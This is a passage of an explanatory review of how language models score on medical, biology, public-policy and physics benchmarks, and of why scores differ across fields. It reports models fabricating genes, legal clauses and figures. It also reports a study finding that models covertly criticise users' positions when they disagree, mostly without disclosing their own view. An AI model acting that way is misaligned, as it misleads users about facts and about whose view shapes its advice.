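In NOHARM the model receives the whole case at once, but doctors usually begin with a complaint and have to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft built MAI-DxO for this kind of work. In this system, a language model plays a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses and choose the next question or test. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases.

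MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. These cases often involve diseases that a generalist may never have seen, and a hospital would normally call in a specialist for them. On more typical emergency cases, which generalists know better, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%, so its lead shrank from 47 percentage points to 33.

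Simulated cases are also easier to diagnose than real ones in some ways. Answers are clear, test results arrive at once, and the patient never forgets a symptom or refuses a scan. Each published case ends in a definite diagnosis, whereas many people who see a doctor have nothing serious. A high score on such cases therefore does not measure how often the system would send healthy people for unnecessary tests.

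Models without this kind of structure may settle on a diagnosis too early. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes researchers who found that doctors keep several diagnoses open and refine them, while language models "collapse prematurely into single answers". A system that has to keep asking questions is less likely to do this, which could explain part of MAI-DxO's success.

### Questions designed to cause trouble

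Some of the worst results for medical chatbots come from *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (BMJ Open, April 2026). In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok) 50 questions each. Two experts rated an answer as problematic if a layperson who followed it without professional guidance could plausibly end up with an ineffective treatment or come to harm. They rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026).

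The researchers designed the questions to "strain" the chatbots towards bad advice. They picked five subjects that attract misinformation (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) and modelled the questions on common searches and familiar false claims. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, notes in *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* that this method may have overstated how often chatbots give problematic answers.

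Open questions, which asked for a list of suggestions, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, far more than questions with a fixed answer that matched the scientific consensus. Asking for a list of treatments encourages a chatbot to include doubtful ones, and the graders paid particular attention to answers that gave science and unsupported claims equal weight. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. They refused only two of the 250 requests and seldom added a warning.

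Models have done better on less hostile questions, but some of their answers were still unsafe. Draelos and colleagues tested four models on 222 questions from patients seeking advice, according to the paper *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that in this study, 21.6% of Claude's answers were problematic and 5% were unsafe. Llama's answers were problematic 43.2% of the time, and Llama and GPT-4o each gave unsafe answers 13% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024.

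*Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a small November 2026 test of newer chatbots, examined 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight contained something inaccurate or misleading, and none contained potentially harmful advice. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave four of the faulty answers, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none. Eleven answers per chatbot about a single injury are weak evidence about medicine in general, but they show that results can be much milder when nobody is trying to mislead the chatbot.

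### Research biology

In biology, too, models have done best on hard questions with settled answers. In *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models on eight benchmarks, ten times each. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on the written questions of a test about practical problems in virology laboratories. Several models also matched or exceeded experts on other benchmarks, including one on planning the steps for copying DNA.

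Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, tested models on a task that requires far less knowledge. Biologists often compare healthy and diseased tissue to find genes that are more active in one than in the other. Standard software produces a table with one row per gene, including a figure for the risk that the difference is a false positive. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 such a table and asked them to pick the genes that met a stated threshold, or to rank the top 20, which a short computer program could do perfectly.

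Each model did every task ten times. Riasat scored how similar two lists were by dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one, so 1 means the lists are identical and 0 means they share no genes.

| Task and measure | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes under the strict threshold: match with the correct list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Genes under a looser threshold: match with the correct list | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
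| Top 20 borderline genes: match with the correct list | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The same ranking task worded in two ways: match between the two lists | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Gene names that were not in the table, per run | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The models gave almost the same lists every time, whether or not the lists were correct. GPT-5.2 chose the same top 20 genes in all ten runs, although few of them belonged in the top 20. A researcher who repeated the request to check the answer would have become more confident in a list that was mostly wrong.

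Two of the results should be read cautiously. One wording of the ranking task stressed statistical significance and the other stressed the size of the difference, so Gemini 3 had some reason to return different lists. Claude Opus 4.5 named 20 genes per run that were not in the table, which suggests that it was not working from the table. Its zeros could be due to either a fault in how it received the data or poor reasoning. The study used only one dataset, but it shows that getting the same answer ten times does not prove that the answer is correct.

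Newer models still score higher on exam questions than on research problems. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 60.3% on the life-science benchmark LifeSciBench and 37.1% on the genetics benchmark GeneBench Pro.

### Why the verdicts differ

ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0% on HealthBench Professional. The Decoder reports that doctors who tried it in their everyday work before its release rated 99.6% of its answers safe and accurate, over 6,924 conversations. Both figures come from the company selling the product, but they can both be right. The benchmark over-represents difficult conversations, while everyday work includes many easy ones. A safety rating also requires only that nothing important is wrong, whereas an answer loses marks on the benchmark's rubric for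 anything missing. For example, an accurate answer about a sore throat can be safe enough for most people but lose marks for not saying when to see a doctor.

The choice of questions and rubric points can change a score even more. OpenAI ran seven of its models from 2024 and 2025 on two smaller versions of HealthBench. One version kept only rubric points that at least two doctors had validated, and the models scored between 82.6% and 92.8% on it. On the other, made up of the 1,000 hardest conversations, the same models scored between 0% and 31.6%. The five-chatbot test resembles the hard version because its questions were meant to find failures, so its 19.6% is not an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use.

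A model can outperform doctors and still be unsafe. Doctors scored only 43.7% on HealthBench Professional, so a model could beat them and still miss a third of the points. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on what the person would do without the model. A model that risks severe harm in one case in ten may help someone who has no access to a specialist, but endanger someone who cancels an appointment because of its answer.

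The age of the models explains some of the remaining disagreement. Tiller and colleagues questioned their chatbots 14 months before the results appeared, and OpenAI replaced its free model at least twice in the first half of 2026 alone. But age does not explain the omissions in NOHARM, because Wu and colleagues measured them in May and June 2026. None of these scores account for people describing their own symptoms wrongly or misreading the reply. Only trials with patients and doctors can measure those mistakes.

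## How well do models answer questions about public policy?

Questions about public policy can be about what the law says, what a policy did, or what the government should do. For example, the text of the law gives the minimum wage for apprentices, and published research can show, as far as the evidence allows, whether New Jersey's 1992 increase reduced employment. But whether the government should raise the minimum wage next year depends partly on how much weight someone gives to low-paid workers, employers and prices, so an answer can't be scored as right or wrong on a benchmark.

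Models from 2024 and 2025 often got details of policy documents wrong. Results were much better in a 2026 test on the effects of past policies, where one model scored 96%. Researchers can measure which way a model leans on what governments should do, but not whether it is correct.

### What a document says

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on about 21,000 questions on Chinese and US federal policy. Recall questions asked for facts such as a publication date. Understanding questions asked about the ideas, interests and institutions behind a policy. Application questions set a practical problem, such as calculating a payment under a funding rule.

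| Type of question | Chinese policy, weakest to strongest model | US policy, weakest to strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 42% to 62% | 46% to 59% |
| Understanding | 56% to 63% | 58% to 69% |
| Application | 69% to 80% | 66% to 77% |

The models did best at application. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models heavily in reasoning, while exact dates and wording are hard to retrieve from memory. About 90% of the recall questions concerned dates or articles, which an official would normally look up. The marking may also explain part of the gap, since only the application questions included open answers that could earn partial credit from model judges.

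Twelve students without policy training took a sample of the same test. Being able to consult the policy texts helped them a great deal with recall but hardly at all with understanding. Looking up the text should likewise correct a model's error about a date more easily than its misreading of a policy's purpose.

In *POLIS-Bench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave models the policy text and asked them to explain clauses, propose solutions to practical problems and judge whether something complied with the rules. DeepSeek-R1 got 77% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 71%, as graded by a language model. Compliance was the hardest task, with average scores of 56% on Chinese policies and 60% on English ones. In one case, the text did not spell out its compliance requirements, and two small models invented a clause about data privacy.

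An answer can also closely match the official wording and be wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's answers resembled the reference answers more than any other model's did, but only 40% were correct. It often repeated clauses without answering the question.

Even the benchmark's creators can miss the difference between what a law requires and what it encourages. One question asked what a law requires technology companies to do to promote public understanding of science. Yang and colleagues praise an answer that lists two actions, running activities for the public and opening company laboratories, but the law requires only the first and encourages the second.

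Both teams also trained small models on policy questions. Yang and colleagues raised one model's accuracy from about 53% to 96%, while Bao and colleagues gained less than two percentage points on understanding. The way they divided their questions between training and testing probably explains much of the difference. Bao and colleagues kept all the questions about a document together, so they tested the model on unfamiliar documents, as an official would when asking about a new regulation. Yang and colleagues divided the questions at random, so their model had probably trained on other questions about the same documents.

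### Filling in a policy survey

The European Commission and the OECD run a survey in which national experts classify their governments' science and innovation policies. In *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o fill in the survey for 845 policies from six countries, using the web pages the experts had cited.

Reported agreement between the model and the experts ranged from 84% to 95% across the survey's categories, but a policy counted as agreement if the two had at least one label in common. For target groups, the people a policy is meant to help, the model ticked an average of 5.6 of 33 possible labels and the experts ticked 4.5. Someone who ticked five labels at random would match at least one of an expert's four about half of the time. The 95% agreement on target groups is well above that, but it does not mean that 95%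 of the labels were right.

The model did worse when it had to state a policy's objectives in its own words. GPT-4o, which also made the comparison, found no overlap with the expert's version in about 36% of cases. The model tended to list the steps for carrying out a policy, whereas the experts described its broader aims. Some of those aims may not have been on the web page. The pages were missing or too short to use for between a quarter and nearly half of each country's policies.

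### Turning research into advice

Officials often need a short brief on what a study means for policy. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 models on 18 tasks, from putting sentences in order to writing a whole brief. The tasks draw on two existing datasets and 85 scientific papers whose authors had also published such a brief.

The top model, Grok-3-beta, averaged 77 out of 100. That average includes tasks that have little to do with policy advice, such as restoring the order of three shuffled sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the judge, gave Grok 87 for writing the brief and its sections. The best model at checking whether evidence supported a claim got about one in seven wrong.

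Expert-reviewed examples showed four common faults in the briefs. Models left out central findings or methods, invented numbers or causal claims, wrote text that was too technical or too long, and gave vague recommendations. Government reports have also appeared with made-up citations. Standard software for comparing texts does little to detect such faults. One widely used measure gave high scores to briefs with whole sections missing, because the remaining words still matched.

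Wu, Furnas and colleagues then trained three models on 639 further pairs of papers and briefs. The largest, Gemma 3 27B, rose from 75 to 86 on summarizing but fell from 85 to 82 on writing briefs. The two smaller models improved at both. This result gives little reason to expect extra training to improve a model that already writes good briefs.

An agency also has to be able to carry out a recommendation. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) took 493 recommendations from British and American reports on care homes, foster care and child protection. They gave three models the evidence behind each one and asked for a recommendation. In one report, inspectors had found staff using a single payment code for different foster-care costs. The official recommendation was for the state to give counties guidance so that the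 state could tell the payments apart.

Experts in the field rated GPT-4o's recommendations about 2.8 out of 3 for relevance to the evidence, but judged only about 60% of them actionable. The study has no matching figure for the official recommendations, some of which may also be hard to act on. No automatic measure closely matched the experts' ratings, and the experts did not agree closely with one another.

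The published scores do not support Edwards and colleagues' further claim that two of the model judges, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+, favoured their own outputs. Both judges rated GPT-4o's recommendations slightly higher on average than Cohere's when the instructions contained no worked example, and both preferred Cohere's when the instructions included one. If each judge had strongly favoured itself, the two would have disagreed. The judges' weak agreement with the experts is a better reason to distrust them.

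### What a policy caused

In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested whether models know the effects of real policies, using 40 cases from published economics and social science. Each case is backed by a randomized trial or another accepted method of isolating the policy's effect. In the best-known case, Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased because the fine had turned a moral duty into a service that parents could buy.

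He sorted the cases by whether an informed layperson would find the result obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. Each of four models answered every case ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. Fourteen cases had yes-or-no questions. In the other 26, called two-sided, the question was whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly without the policy.

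| Cases | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 96.3% | 79.8% | 74.7% | 67.6% |
| 26 two-sided | 94.3% | 69.6% | 61.7% | 51.7% |
| 8 counter-intuitive two-sided | 94.5% | 73.5% | 64.8% | 43.2% |

GPT-5.2 did very well in the May 2026 test, and OpenAI has released several newer models since. For comparison, three people with training in economics, statistics and medicine got 63% to 65% of the cases right. The two-sided rows are more informative than the overall score. The models got 98.7% of the yes-or-no questions right, but the correct answer to all 14 was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

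The study's main finding is that telling models to think step by step helped less in counter-intuitive cases than in obvious ones. The study measured this effect in odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 50% chance gives odds of 1 and an 80% chance gives odds of 4. In the obvious cases, thinking step by step multiplied the odds of a right answer by 17.3. In the counter-intuitive cases, the multiplier was only 0.278 times as large, or about 4.8. If a model would otherwise get a case right half of the time, its accuracy would therefore rise to about 95% (17.3 ÷ 18.3) in an obvious case and about 83% (4.8 ÷ 5.8) in a counter-intuitive one.

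He calls this a paradox, but thinking step by step still helped considerably with the counter-intuitive cases, just less than with the obvious ones.

The study also identifies intuitiveness as the dominant influence on accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak. Across all the prompts, the models got 68.2% of the obvious two-sided cases right and 69% of the counter-intuitive ones. Three of the four models did slightly better on the counter-intuitive cases than on two-sided cases overall. But this near-tie hides large differences between prompts. The last column of this table is calculated from the study's published averages.

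| Prompt | 8 counter-intuitive cases | 18 obvious or ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed template for reasoning | 85% | 98% |
| "Think step by step" | 84% | 97% |
| Plain question | 70% | 73% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 65% | 48% |
| Some analysts say the policy had no effect | 42% | 31% |

Surprising results seem harder for a model that reasons first, but intuitiveness alone cannot explain why they were easier with the last two prompts.

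He's main argument for intuitiveness is that about two-thirds of the remaining variation in accuracy, on the statistical scale used, lay between cases. This shows that some cases were much harder than others, but not why. The statistical model already accounted for the three categories of intuitiveness, so the two-thirds describes differences that the categories did not explain. The categories are also uncertain. He assigned them alone, and the three human annotators agreed only modestly, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

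The wording of the questions may have made some cases hard. The models had to predict what would have happened *without* the policy, so the correct answer for the day-care fines is that lateness would have decreased. Because the fines increased lateness, a model could easily answer "increase" by mistake. For California's 1988 tobacco controls, the answer key lists "increase", presumably because people would have smoked more without them. But smoking was already falling and might have kept falling more slowly without the controls, so "decrease" would also be defensible. Thinking step by step may have helped partly by clarifying such questions.

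The two hardest cases were the day-care fines, at 39%, and US laws that allow people to carry concealed guns, at 38%. In the answer key, the correct response is that the gun laws increased violent crime, but researchers still dispute this, as He acknowledges. A model marked wrong on that question is therefore less clearly mistaken than one that gets a date wrong.

Asking each question ten times and taking the most common answer did little to correct such errors, raising accuracy on the counter-intuitive two-sided cases from 69% to 71.9%. Because He chose prominent studies that were probably in the models' training data, even GPT-5.2's score of 96.3% is a poor guide to how well it would predict the effects of a new policy.

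### What should be done

Some researchers worry that chatbots steer people towards timid policies. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* summarizes a study that asked four chatbots about nine environmental problems. The chatbots consistently proposed incremental measures over radical ones, stressed the responsibility of governments more than that of businesses and investors, and largely ignored indigenous and local knowledge. In *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, the political scientist Hamish van der Ven warns that people who trust such answers uncritically may support ineffective measures.

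Models may be cautious on some subjects and ambitious on others. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) compared proposals for reforming social security in China. DeepSeek-R1 suggested more sweeping reforms than human researchers did, with several government departments working together towards numerical targets.

Calling either tendency a bias requires a standard for how bold a good answer should be. A campaigner may think a small carbon tax is too timid, while a minister with a narrow majority may see it as the only measure that can pass. Counting the proposals in published research would not provide that standard, because researchers have their own habits and political views.

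Actual government spending is also an imperfect standard, though it seems more objective. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. On average, the models gave about 15% to pensions, while European governments spend 40% to 45% of their social budgets on pensions and older people. The models gave housing about four times its actual share. The paper treats these differences as signs of an implicit social policy that the models share.

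Part of the gap probably comes from the form the models had to fill in. It included education, justice and the environment, which get almost nothing in the real budgets used for comparison, so any money the models gave these areas left less for the others. Only five of the form's 72 lines were for pensions and seven for housing, so splitting the money equally among the lines would give pensions 6.9% and housing 9.7%. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8%, close to their share under an equal split, but Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 26% in Spain and 20% in Germany.

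Even a perfect comparison would show only that a model's answers differ from current policy. Governments spend heavily on pensions partly because past governments promised them, and a voter may reasonably want more spent on housing.

*Street-Level AI* (2025), which had models rank people for homelessness services, faces a similar difficulty with decisions about individuals. The models' rankings had little relation to official priority scores and sometimes ran opposite to them. The rankings were also worse than those scores at predicting who received help. These results are a good reason not to let a model replace the official system, whose priorities came out of a political process, but they don't prove that every departure from that system was unfair.

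Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, measured a model's influence without deciding which answer is right. They put 220 contested questions, 50 of them about public policy, to six recent models. They first made each model choose between two opposing positions. Then, in new conversations, they asked it for help, once as a user who leaned toward one position and once as a user who leaned toward the other.

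Two judge models scored each reply from +4 (strongly for the tested model's own choice) to −4 (strongly against it). Suppose the tested model's reply scores +3 when the user shares its view and −1 when the user opposes it. The average, +1, measures how much the advice favors the model's own view. Half the difference, 2, measures how much the advice shifts toward the user's view.

On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 argued for its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies, though for different reasons. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Claude on only 4%. All six could argue either side convincingly when asked, so the differences must come from how their developers trained them.

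Forcing a choice may create a preference that the model would not otherwise show, and a test with only two positions cannot detect whether a model leaves out a third. But the method reveals influence that a user could not see. Across all the subjects, when users described a question they had been asked and said which way they leaned, the replies criticized their position one-sidedly 46% of the time if the model had chosen the other side, and 16% if it had chosen the same one. Of the critical replies, 85% did not mention that the model had a view of its own.

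## Are some fields really harder for models than others?

The best models tested scored above 95% on environmental calculations and on the effects of past policies, but about 63% on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. This gap is weak evidence that medicine is the hardest of the three fields, because the medical test was the only one that asked for full written replies, and OpenAI had made it difficult on purpose.

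Studies that test models in several fields find gaps between the fields, often of 8 to 25 percentage points, but many of these gaps could have come from the choice of questions. Models don't reliably do worst in broad fields, where an answer has to combine several kinds of knowledge, which weakens the case that breadth explains the uneven results. In the one study that gave every field the same kinds of task, the kind of task affected results far more than the field did.

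### Physics problems with a definite answer

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to produce a new answer. One problem, for example, was to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a result about black holes in five dimensions. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to solve it. The answers were too specific to guess, and software could mark them because they were numbers.

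The models worked as agents, meaning they could write and run programs while answering. They attempted every problem once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 21 | 26 |

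GPT-6 Astra's 49 solutions cost less than three dollars each on average. The problem it missed, which no other model solved either, gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues concede that the intended solution involves some wordplay. Most of the models did about as well without web search, which suggests that they had memorized much of the physics literature.

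Theoretical physics is a broad field. The problems span 11 areas, from fluid flow to cosmology, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. This breadth evidently did not hinder the best models. But each problem was narrow, with a known method and one right answer, because the researchers had asked for problems of that kind.

The test therefore leaves out the parts of physics that have no answer key, such as deciding which question is worth asking. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are still weak at this. They seldom switch to a simpler related problem when the original is too hard, and when asked to propose new problems, they dwell on details that a physicist might find dull. The researchers did not measure these weaknesses.

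### Gaps between fields

*SciHorizon* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on 5,234 questions from five fields. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the highest-ranked models.

| Model | Life sciences | Chemistry | Earth and space | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.3 | 77.2 | 74.2 | 76.1 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 69.6 |
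| o3-mini | 66.6 | 74.6 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with reasoning) | 64.5 | 73.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 70.1 |

Each model scored 8 to 10 points higher in its best field than in its worst. For the ten highest-ranked models, the weakest field was usually life sciences or physics. It was never Earth and space science, although that is arguably the broadest of the five fields, covering oceans, rocks, weather and planets.

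Each of these scores is the average of four parts, which are knowledge, understanding, reasoning and values (a test of research ethics). Qin and colleagues tested understanding with a different dataset in each field. The life science questions came from medical exams and patient cases, while the chemistry questions came from a collection of molecules and their descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100 on understanding in chemistry, but no model scored above 66.4 on it in life sciences. Understanding makes up a quarter of each score, so this difference alone would put Gemini's chemistry score at least 8.4 points above its life science score. The actual gap is 7.9 points, so it may be due more to the choice of datasets than to any difference in difficulty between the fields.

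Larger gaps appear in *ADRA-Bank* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which covers ten fields with 20 academic papers each. The researchers turned each paper into a research question, and AI agents searched the web and wrote a report to answer it. Experts had prepared 15 to 20 true-or-false statements about each paper, and GPT-4o used them to check the report. OpenAI's agent got 66% of these checks right in biology and 45% in finance. Google's got 73% and 48%. In environmental science, OpenAI's agent got 64%, one of its better results, and Google's got 61%, about average for that agent.

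Guo and colleagues suggest that agents do better in fields that are well represented in their training data. Poor search results in finance could also explain the difference, because the agents had to find their own evidence. In a separate test, the researchers gave models the correct sources and a plan for the report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then averaged 78% across the fields, compared with 60% for Google's searching agent, so much of the shortfall came from planning and searching. The type of paper also mattered. In medicine, OpenAI's agent scored 74% on questions based on single studies and 55% on those based on reviews, a difference nearly as large as the one between its best and worst fields.

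The largest gap comes from a test of small models. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixed 960 ordinary questions with 240 that have no known answer, such as who painted an invented mural. Models earned points for answering the ordinary questions correctly and for saying "I don't know" to the others. The best of the nine models, Qwen3.5-9B, scored 25% in medicine and between 59% and 72% in the other four subjects (science, trivia, common sense and multi-step questions).

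The medical questions seem to be missing their answer options, which may explain why models do so badly on them here. They come from a collection of four-option exam questions, but a sample question asks which condition is *not* seen in the liver of a chronic alcoholic and expects "chronic hepatitis" without listing any conditions to choose from. Many other answers would also be true. A sample question on common sense does list its five options.

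The scores support this explanation. FLAN-T5-Base, a very small and old model that never said "I don't know", scored 64% on common sense and less than 2% in medicine. Guessing at random among four options would have scored about 20% in medicine, even allowing for the questions with no answer. A score that far below chance makes sense only if the model had no options to guess from. Meng and colleagues warn that the medical questions are for evaluating models and should not guide care.

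### The type of task

None of these studies gave every field the same kind of question. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, came closer with a test of data analysis. They had GPT-4o propose scientific scenarios, such as plants under stress, and then built 50 artificial datasets from them, ten in each of five fields. Every dataset supports the same six types of task:

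- describing the data;
- inferring whether a pattern holds more widely;
- exploring the data for patterns that suggest a hypothesis;
- predicting new values;
- estimating the effect of an intervention;
- explaining the mechanism behind a result.

The table gives the average percentage of open-ended questions that the models answered correctly.

| Task | Biology | Chemistry | Environment | Geography | Physics |
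|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe | 71.6 | 75.8 | 80.1 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| Infer | 43.6 | 45.2 | 49.2 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Explore | 35.6 | 37.4 | 40.7 | 30.9 | 33.8 |
| Predict | 22.5 | 27.6 | 34.9 | 29.6 | 29.5 |
| Estimate an effect | 32.5 | 32.1 | 40.1 | 33.2 | 32.5 |
| Explain a mechanism | 29.6 | 33.0 | 36.6 | 24.9 | 31.3 |
| **All tasks** | **39.2** | **41.9** | **46.9** | **39.9** | **41.4** |

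The best and worst fields are about 8 points apart. Averaged over the fields, the easiest and hardest tasks are 47 points apart, with description at 76% and prediction at 29%. Even without description, which is an outlier, the tasks differ by 17 points, about twice as much as the fields. An environmental scientist should therefore expect a model to be much less reliable at predicting next year's measurements than at summarizing existing ones.

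The field still made some difference. Models did best in environmental science on all six tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if broad fields were harder. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the environmental datasets, which contained more smoothly varying quantities and simple trends. Each field had only ten artificial datasets, so different scenarios might have changed the ranking of the fields. The team also tested three models on 527 questions about real data, where description and inference again tended to be easier than exploration and prediction.

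The averages include some weak models, but the best ones show the same pattern. GPT-5.4 got 95% of the descriptive questions right and 35% of the predictive ones. These models date from early 2026 or earlier.

### Does involving more disciplines make a question harder?

A field can be broad while the questions in it are narrow, so a better test of breadth would count the disciplines that each question involves. *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science* does this. Its authors, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, built a climate model called Fuxi-Climate by training an existing model, Qwen2.5-32B, on a large collection of climate texts and 19,110 instructions checked by experts. (It is a language model that answers questions about climate, and does not simulate the climate.)

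Fuxi-Climate was then tested on 7,777 questions, each labelled with the disciplines it draws on. About three-quarters of the questions involve at least two disciplines. On the 2,327 specialized questions, Fuxi-Climate's performance rose by 19% as the number of disciplines increased. Qwen2.5-32B, without the extra training, also improved by about 5%. Both models should have done worse if combining disciplines made questions harder.

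Breadth could still make a question harder, because the result comes from comparing different questions. A question labelled with five disciplines may be worded more generally or contain more clues to the answer.

The models did much worse on 220 open-ended tasks about matters such as cutting emissions, adapting to climate risks and sharing the costs fairly. These have no single correct answer. The researchers listed five things that a good answer to each kind of task should cover, in order. For a task about cutting emissions, these were:

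1. the present emissions and constraints;
2. the available measures;
3. how the measures affect one another;
4. the trade-offs and side benefits;
5. whether the plan is credible and what could go wrong.

A model judged which points each answer covered, and the first missed point marked where the answer "broke down". Fewer than 20% of the answers from general-purpose models reached the final stage, which requires a coherent plan or policy.

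That figure sounds worse than it is. The judge checked whether an answer covered the points, not whether it was correct, and one early omission could count as a breakdown even if a sensible plan followed. Success on such a measure has to fall with each additional point. If a model has a 70% chance of covering each point, independently of the others, it will cover all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The test also had no narrow open-ended tasks for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of breadth from the effect of asking for a long, complete answer.

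The separate scores for trade-offs and uncertainty are more informative. Fuxi-Climate properly analysed the main trade-off in 99 of the 220 tasks and built uncertainty into its reasoning in 104. No other model scored higher on either measure, so every model tested fell short on each in more than half of the tasks. An official choosing between building a sea wall and moving a village inland needs this kind of analysis.

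The comparison with other models deserves less weight. The researchers were testing their own model, mainly against systems from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. They also gave it credit for resembling IPCC reports, which were part of its training material. Most researchers would not call its lead over an older climate language model on that measure statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twelve (p = 0.08).

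### Why raw scores mislead

Nobody has matched the difficulty of questions across fields, and difficulty can greatly change the results even within one field. On the 602 test problems without figures in *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, GPT-6 Astra scores 90.4% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 88.2%. On the research problems in TheoPhysEval, with web search, they score 98% and 54%. How good DeepSeek's model seems at physics therefore depends on the test, and any comparison of its physics and medicine scores would too.

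Scores also differ between topics within a field. In the university-level test, GPT-6 Astra scored 94% on atomic physics and 80% on optics, a wider gap than the one between whole sciences in SciHorizon. But the test had only 51 optics problems, and GPT-6 Sol, a related OpenAI model, scored 86% by getting three more of them right.

The format of the questions can reverse the order of difficulty. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to explain mechanisms in its own words, it was right 47% of the time, making this one of its weakest tasks. With four options to choose from, it was right 83% of the time, and only description was easier. Its accuracy in estimating the effect of an intervention fell from 53% on open questions to 41% on multiple choice. If one field's benchmark uses open questions and another's uses multiple choice, their scores will differ for that reason alone.

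The types of question in Fuxi-Climate differ between fields. Only 7 of the 387 questions labelled as medicine required a written answer or extended reasoning, compared with 222 of the 258 labelled as chemical engineering. A model could therefore score higher on medicine even if it knew no more about medicine than about chemical engineering.

Answer keys also contain mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model had been right in every such case. Shi and colleagues removed about 1,100 unreliable questions before running their test, including some that were ambiguous or did not match their data.

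Such checks miss some errors. ADRA-Bank's worked example has 15 statements about a building material made with biochar, a kind of charcoal. The answer key marks three of them false, but all three are negatively worded and appear to be true. One says that the material does *not* absorb more than 50% water, and the paper behind the question measured 19.4%. A report with the correct figure would lose a mark, though one example cannot show how common the mistake is.

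Errors in an answer key distort comparisons most when the models are strong. Suppose 2% of the answers in a physics key are wrong, and 15% in a biology key. A model that never made a mistake would score 98% in physics and 85% in biology, so it would seem weaker in biology. Key errors may well be more common in fields where answers are harder to check, which would make those fields look harder for models than they are.

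### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would set the same tasks in every field, as Shi and colleagues did, but would use real evidence and a single format. CLINB's climate questions came from real users and would be a good starting point if researchers collected and graded questions on medicine and policy in the same way. Every model would need the same access to search. Specialists who had not written the questions would have to check the answer keys, even where a model's answer matches the key, because both can be wrong.

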